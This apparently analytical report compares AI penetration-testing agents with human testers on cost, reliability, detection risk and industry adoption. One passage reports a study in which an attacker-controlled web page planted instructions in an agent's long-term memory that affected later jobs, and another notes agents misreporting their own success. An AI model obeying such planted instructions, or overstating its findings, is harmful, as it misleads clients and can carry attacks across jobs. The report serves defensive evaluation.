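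The cost comparison depends most on the professionals' pay. Their fee comes to about $200 an hour, more than three times the average salary rate of about $60. A testing firm has to charge more than its employees' salaries, so $60 is too low for a commissioned test, but a company with its own testers might pay closer to that. Lin and colleagues say ARTEMIS performs well "at a fraction of the cost", which is true only if human testers charge consulting rates or the agent can work with little supervision.

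Chance also affects these thresholds. If the assessors had rejected one more of A2's findings, the professionals would have become cheaper than A2 once a check cost about $625, instead of $1,160. The professionals also differed in cost per valid finding. P1 supplied 13 valid findings for $2,000, or $154 each before checking, while P7 supplied three at $667 each.

Two other costs are harder to estimate. Building ARTEMIS took a research team's time, although others can now use the published code for free. Testing can also damage live systems. Lin and colleagues warn that large scans can disrupt important services and that some database attacks can alter or delete data. They saw no unsafe or out-of-scope activity in their study, but one serious outage could cost more than all the tests combined.

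The model also leaves out missed flaws. An agent that reported one easy flaw for $10 and then stopped would rank as the best value. Cost per valid finding is therefore a reasonable way to compare the cost of two reports, but a poor guide for a client who will treat the report as complete.

### What an attacker can afford

Attackers can run an agent many times and use only the successful runs. On AISI's Zero Energy network, the median run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra, according to Zorz. AISI tested the models with their safeguards disabled, so an attacker couldn't get the same result just by paying for access. But the prices suggest that a determined attacker could afford many attempts.

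Being noticed might. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, that defenders notice a failed attempt with probability d, and that the attacker can keep trying until one of the two happens. If the attempts are independent, then:

Chance of eventual success = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × d)

| Chance that defenders notice a failure | Success rate 30% per attempt | Success rate 5% per attempt |
|---|---|---|
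| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 81% | 34% |
| 50% | 46% | 10% |
| 100% | 30% | 5% |

If nobody notices failures, an unreliable agent is as good as a reliable one for an attacker with enough time and money. Even a small chance of being noticed changes this, especially for the less reliable agent. If each failed attempt has a 10% chance of being noticed and ending the attack, an agent that succeeds on 5% of attempts goes from certain eventual success to about a one in three chance.

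The Stanford study can't provide a value for d, because the university's IT staff knew about the test and let flagged actions through, so neither side had much reason to avoid detection. Nobody knows which side the staff would otherwise have caught first. ARTEMIS could attack several machines at once, which might have set off more alarms than a person working alone, but P2 also began with scans at near-maximum speed.

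Zero Energy can't provide a value for d either. Automated protection on its machines could block an action, but no defender was investigating alarms and shutting the agent out. The network also had no real users, whose ordinary activity can hide or expose an intruder.

Sperisen and colleagues at RAND call for tests with active defenders who can detect and counter an attack. One reason is that the best agents now solve so many capture-the-flag challenges and simulated networks without defenders that these can't measure further progress. Another is that AI may help defenders as well as attackers, which a test of attack alone can't show. They acknowledge that tests with defenders are much more complex and expensive, and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. A comparison of agents and people would therefore need to test both against the same defenders, or equally good ones.

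How an agent fails would matter more in a test on a defended network, where trying a hundred variations of a failed login could lock accounts and reveal the attack. On a practice website, the agent loses little except time. A person who drops an unpromising approach early may find fewer flaws but stay unnoticed for longer. No published comparison shows how large this difference is.

### Losing track between stages

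The California State University review of 111 studies found that agents often lose track of passwords and other details when an attack moves from one stage to the next. Markovic reports that agents may use outdated information or connect a password with the wrong machine or user. When agents fail to move from one hacked machine to another, the reviewers say the cause is usually an outdated picture of the network.

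The reviewers cite a 31% success rate from the benchmark in *PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) to show how much worse agents do on whole attacks than on single stages. The benchmark has 12 practice web systems and divides a test into six stages, from collecting information to revising a failed attack. PentestGPT succeeded in 39% of attempts when a person carried out its instructions and 31% when the process was automated. Two fully autonomous agents, VulnBot and PentestAgent, succeeded in 6% and 3%.

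A low success rate on whole attacks doesn't by itself show that agents lose track of earlier steps. An agent with a perfect memory and an 82% chance of getting through each of six stages would complete all six only about 30% of the time. In *PentestEval*, the nine models also did poorly at some individual stages, averaging only about 0.25 out of 1 for choosing which weakness to attack and for writing the attack.

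The 31% figure is also out of date as a measure of the best agents. The benchmark's models ranged from GPT-3.5 to Claude 3.7 and others from 2025. OpenAI's newer models succeeded in every completed run on Zero Energy, which they could hardly have done if they regularly lost important passwords or routes. Weaker, cheaper models may still have the problem, and many commercial tests could use them to save money.

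An agent that loses track of what it has found may correctly report an exposed password but never discover that it opens the payroll server. The client would then underestimate how far an intruder could get, and the problem is easy to overlook because every finding in the report would be true. The agent might also connect a password with the wrong machine and try it on a system outside the agreed scope.

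As a safeguard, the reviewers recommend that before an agent tries a password it has found, it should have a record of where the password came from, whose it is, when it expires and which system the agent may try it on. They also want agents to undo every change they make to files, permissions and settings, and researchers to measure how well agents do this. Tests should record locked accounts, disrupted services and the actions that security tools detected. A client would care about these errors, but they don't lower a score based on captured flags or valid findings.

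Agents that keep a memory between jobs may also carry the effects of an attack from one job to the next. One study in the review found that an attacker-controlled web page could plant instructions in an agent's long-term memory that affected its later work on other sites. A malicious page can also deceive a human tester, but the tester is unlikely to follow its instructions when working for the next client.

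The reviewers advise against letting the model that acts also judge its own success, and the cost model can estimate how much a separate check would save. If such a check had removed all five of A1's rejected findings at negligible cost, A1's cost per valid finding would have fallen from $30 + 1.83c to $30 + c, where c is the cost of a human check. A1 would then have been cheaper than the professionals for any value of c. Validators like XBOW's are one way to add a separate check, though they would not have helped ARTEMIS find the remote-control page it missed.

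### How testers divide the work

In late 2026 most testing firms use AI, but few let it attack on its own. CREST, an international body that accredits security testing firms, surveyed 26 providers of threat-led penetration tests, in which testers imitate the attackers a client is most likely to face. The survey focused on financial services. *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that 81% of the providers had moved beyond experiments with AI. They used it most often for reporting and assessment, then for gathering information and preparing the test.

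None of the 11 regulated providers that answered a question about autonomy let AI carry out testing activities on its own, but one commercial provider did. The firms' main concerns were control of the scope and operation, and client data and confidentiality, rather than false positives. 68% ranked each of these two concerns among their top three risks. Sixteen of the 26 (62%) said that autonomous testing should require the client's explicit approval.

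These answers describe what firms permit and don't measure how well agents perform. A regulated firm may have to keep a person in charge even if an agent would make fewer mistakes. CREST is also not a neutral observer, since the firms it accredits earn money from skilled testers. It has also begun to accredit AI-enabled testing, and the first ten providers joined in September (Poireault, *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*, 2026).

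Requiring human approval can make a test less realistic. Threat-led tests often measure how well a client's defenders detect and respond to an attack. If the agent has to wait for permission before each step, the defenders get more time than a real intruder would give them. Pogorelec reports that CREST advises firms to document such changes and consider how they affect the conclusions.

According to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *資安滲透測試大舉導入AI* (2026), 92% of the providers consider validating AI output an essential skill for the coming year, and 88% expect to need more testers with AI expertise.

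CREST's separate research on ordinary penetration tests, *AI in Penetration Testing*, shows a similar pattern. In that research, 47% of organisations use AI for reporting and 44% for scanning, but only 9% use autonomous agents.

The Pentest-Tools.com survey covers 158 practitioners who use AI tools at work, only 18% of whom are penetration testers or members of similar attack teams. About 74% use AI to scan for vulnerabilities and 69% to write reports, but only 37% use it to exploit flaws or combine them into longer attacks, and 25% use it after a break-in.

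Pentest-Tools.com suggests that practitioners keep AI away from the stages where mistakes do the most harm. This is plausible, because a person can delete a bad sentence from a report but may not be able to undo a bad action on a live server. But it means they use AI least for the work where the best agents have recently improved most.

Checking findings is already a burden for many respondents. Of the 147 who had used AI to generate findings, 27% said that more than a quarter of the findings needed significant manual work. Only 20% of all respondents said they had a process that could handle a single test with more than 500 possible vulnerabilities, and 30% said it would be unmanageable. The cost model doesn't capture this problem because it gives the 500th check the same cost as the first. Once a team runs out of time, each further false positive can delay the repair of a real flaw.

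A survey asked practitioners about their biggest frustration with AI tools, and about a third of the answers named false positives or invented findings. Practitioners also ranked the false positive rate above price when choosing a tool, by 63% to 47%. But people can complain only about errors they notice, and missed vulnerabilities are hard to notice, so the survey can't show whether false positives or misses did more harm.

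Other surveys come from companies whose conclusions tend to favour what they sell. Cobalt, which sells tests by people supported by AI, found that only 9% of respondents trusted automated AI scanning (Muncaster, 2026, *Trust in Automated AI Vulnerability Scanning Collapses to 9%*). The share of organisations relying only on AI automation for their tests had fallen by 20 percentage points. In what appears to be the same survey, more than three-quarters said their AI scanning tools had missed critical flaws (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Less than one in ten of cybersecurity pros trust AI testing tools*).

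Intruder, which sells automated security testing, surveyed 500 leaders. According to The Hacker News' *Quality Isn’t The Main Worry About AI Pentesting* (2026), 55% reported using AI penetration testing across their environments, and they worried more about data privacy and the safety of live systems than about quality.

Intruder's 55% and CREST's 9% probably measure different things. A scanner with an AI feature could count as AI penetration testing in one survey but not as an autonomous agent in the other. Cobalt asked about scanning, so its results reveal little about agents that exploit what they find. Concern about live systems still appears in both Intruder's and CREST's results, even though the two organisations have different commercial interests.

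### Agents with people, or agents alone

The strongest reason to combine agents and people is that they miss different flaws. Judging by the titles in the Stanford study's list, at most three of A2's nine valid findings repeat something P1 reported. A client who had hired P1 and then run A2 would have learned of at least six more flaws for $590, or less than $100 each, excluding the cost of checking A2's findings. Hiring P2 as well as P1 would have added about seven for $2,000, or $286 each. But P2 reported the remote-control page, which both ARTEMIS runs missed.

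The case for agents alone rests mainly on how often they can work. Networks change, and a flaw that appears the day after an annual test could stay open for a year. If flaws appear at random times and each test has the same independent chance of finding a given flaw, then:

Average time to discovery = T × (1/r − 1/2)

Here T is the time between tests, and r is the chance that one test finds the flaw. An annual test that always catches the flaw would find a new one after six months on average. An agent run monthly, with a 26% chance of finding it each time, would take about 3.3 months. Strix with Claude Sonnet 4.6 had roughly that recall on practice applications. Twelve runs at A1's price would cost $2,184, not much more than one of the Stanford professionals cost.

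Repeating the test doesn't help with a flaw that the agent misses every time, because r is zero for that flaw. It therefore makes sense to run agents often, to catch flaws that a single run might miss by chance, and to have people test less often, concentrating on the kinds of flaw that agents keep missing. The client would also need to keep a record of rejected findings to avoid checking the same false positives every month.

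Adding a person does not always improve an agent's work. In RAND's earlier trial, people with chatbots rarely solved the harder challenges that Claude Code later solved almost unaided. A person who has to approve or carry out every step can slow down a capable agent, and one who doesn't understand the attack may misdirect it. People are likely to help more by choosing targets, checking important findings and looking where the agent has not.

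No published study seems to have tested people, agents and mixed teams on the same live network with the same budget. Until one does, the best argument for combining people and agents is that their findings overlap so little. That argument is weaker for newer agents, which may find much of what ARTEMIS missed. An organisation that wants to check a test copy of its website often could reasonably use an agent alone, since a mistake there would do little damage. On a hospital or payment network, somebody should be able to stop the agent at once, even if supervision costs more than the agent.
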